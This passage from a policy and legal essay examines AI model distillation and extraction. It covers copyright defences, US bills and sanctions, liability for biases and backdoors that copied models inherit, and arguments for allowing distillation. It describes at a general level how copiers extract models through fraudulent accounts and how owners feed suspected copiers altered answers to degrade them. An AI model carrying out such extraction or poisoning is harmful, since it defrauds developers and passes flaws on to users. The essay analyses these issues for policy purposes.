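The owner of a target model could draw two arguments from Thomson Reuters v. ROSS. The first is that someone who extracts a model to compete with it is, like ROSS, copying in order to replace the original. The second is that extraction harms a potential market, because the owner might license its model's answers for training. The trial court counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used its data that way (Ballard Spahr, 2025).

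But fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, so it matters only if someone holds a copyright. Human editors wrote Westlaw's headnotes. An owner whose model wrote the answers might hold no copyright in them and lose before the court considered competition.

The ruling could also hurt the companies that complain of extraction. If training a competing product on others' work is unfair, authors and publishers can make the same argument against those companies. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, around $3,000 per book, according to Fortune (2026). The judge had found that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use but let the claims about pirated copies proceed, so the settlement does not establish that training on books is illegal. Courts could treat extraction the same way, penalising fraudulent access while allowing the training.

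### Bills and sanctions

Congress has not yet passed a law aimed at distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) by 43 votes to 0 in April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill would require the government to identify foreign companies that extract closed American models and publish a list of them. Officials would then decide whether to put them on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The president could also freeze their assets.

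In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, although its sponsors could reintroduce it.

Maldonado supports the bill but objects to how it defines extraction. The definition relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change whenever they like. Maldonado would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. The government should also have to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it lists, since much of that evidence would probably come from the AI developers themselves.

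A narrower bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared in October. It would direct NIST to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers.

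The White House has acted mainly through memos. In April, it promised to share information with American developers and to "explore" ways of holding foreign copiers accountable. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation, though Zhipu was already on the list for other reasons. The government may not need a new law to go further. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the think tank IAPS suggests using the Entity List or a 2022 law that authorises sanctions for trade secret theft.

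### What inherited flaws add to a case

An inherited flaw can help show that a copier used the target's answers, but it does not show that doing so was illegal. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone company had put fictitious entries in its directory to catch copiers, and four of those entries appeared in a competitor's book. The copying was not in doubt, but the company lost in the US Supreme Court because copyright did not protect its alphabetical list of names and numbers. A model's owner who finds its peculiar errors in a surrogate could also prove copying and still lose.

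Flaws also make a copy less valuable. A buyer may have to test a surrogate for biases, backdoors and leaked personal data, and then pay to fix any it finds. If a court based damages on what the copier gained, the copier could argue that a flawed surrogate was worth less than the target. A flaw that helped the owner prove copying could therefore also reduce the owner's compensation.

Some owners may add flaws deliberately. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. Zhan and colleagues showed that altered answers can leave a surrogate worse at maths than it was before training. If the alteration only weakens a surrogate's skills, it mainly harms the copier. But people who use the surrogate may also rely on its wrong answers, and an owner could send altered answers to an honest customer by mistake.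 An owner who caused a flaw on purpose would find it harder to deny responsibility than one whose model was flawed by accident.

### Who answers for the harm?

Suppose a lender uses a surrogate that another company extracted from a third company's model. The surrogate gives women lower credit scores because it learned to do so from its target. No court appears to have decided how to divide responsibility between companies in these positions when the flaw was copied through extraction.

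The lender is the easiest to hold responsible. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate by sex, wherever the model learned the bias, and the lender can compare the scores of similar men and women before using the model. Its best excuse is that it did not know where the model came from. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another House committee, notes that people can adapt and rename a downloaded model without disclosing its origin. Not knowing the origin makes it harder to know what to test for, but the lender can still check its own decisions for discrimination.

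The case against the copier is also strong. It chose to train on answers it had not checked, and it can test and correct the surrogate before release. A copier that sells the model may know more about its training than any customer does. Sometimes the copier even chooses the bias. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive queries, probably to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

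A new EU product liability directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a victim can claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed data without proving that the maker was careless. The maker remains just as liable if a hacker or other third party exploits the defect. The directive could therefore cover a surrogate with an inherited security hole. But it does not cover discrimination as such, and it exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Victims may also find it difficult to collect compensation if whoever copied the model is abroad.

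The argument for holding the target's owner responsible is that the flaw began with its model. Developers know that others copy their models, so some harm from copies is foreseeable, particularly if the owner knew about a dangerous flaw and kept quiet. However, an owner who forbade the copying did not choose the surrogate's training data, sell the surrogate or have any chance to fix it. The flaw may also have come from the surrogate's base model, and often only the copier can run the controls needed to find out. Holding the owner liable in these circumstances would make it pay for harm caused by products it tried to prevent.

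The owner's position is weaker if it permitted the distillation. A licence can set out who must test the surrogate and who pays if it causes harm, but it cannot take away the rights of someone who never signed it. Courts have begun to consider claims against companies that supply AI tools. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday as an agent of the employers that used its screening software. That reasoning fits a supplier that performs part of the employer's work, but it fits poorly when the target's owner has no dealings with the company that uses the surrogate.

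Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude to produce training data, and that some of these conversations contained names, email addresses and company secrets. Those three companies are the obvious ones to hold responsible, but a business that later uses one of their models may also have duties. The EU's data protection authorities advised in 2024 that anyone deploying a model should check whether its developer processed personal data unlawfully.

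### The case for permitting distillation

The companies that complain of extraction do not object to distillation itself. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate" and notes that developers routinely distil their own models. In July, Nvidia published a letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face asking policymakers not to confuse distillation with unauthorised data collection. According to Caixin Global, they wanted narrow legal and commercial remedies for unlawful extraction instead of broad restrictions. The signatories have an interest in the outcome. Meta, for instance, released an open model in August that it had trained with distillation. But Maldonado draws the same distinction between the technique and the means of access when arguing for legislation.

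Developers who want to own their models' answers must explain why training on those answers should be treated differently from their own training on other people's work. As Johnson notes, artists and media organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission or payment. Developers can reply that reading public pages is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names. That is a good argument against fraud, but it does not show that they own what a model writes for a paying customer.

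Broad ownership would also make the flaws harder to find. Fairness auditors who rebuild a model, and security researchers such as Wallace and colleagues, have to collect the target model's answers systematically. If that counted as theft, an owner could use the law to stop a critic from documenting discrimination or a security hole. Maldonado therefore wants explicit protection for academic research, security testing and open-source development.

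A rule against fraudulent access would not affect most of this work, but it would miss some copying. A company can buy conversations that a reseller has saved, or collect answers that users have posted online, without opening an account. A ban on all training on such material would apply to many developers who did not know where it came from, including some who gathered it from the web by accident. But if such training were allowed, a copier could pay someone else to break the rules.
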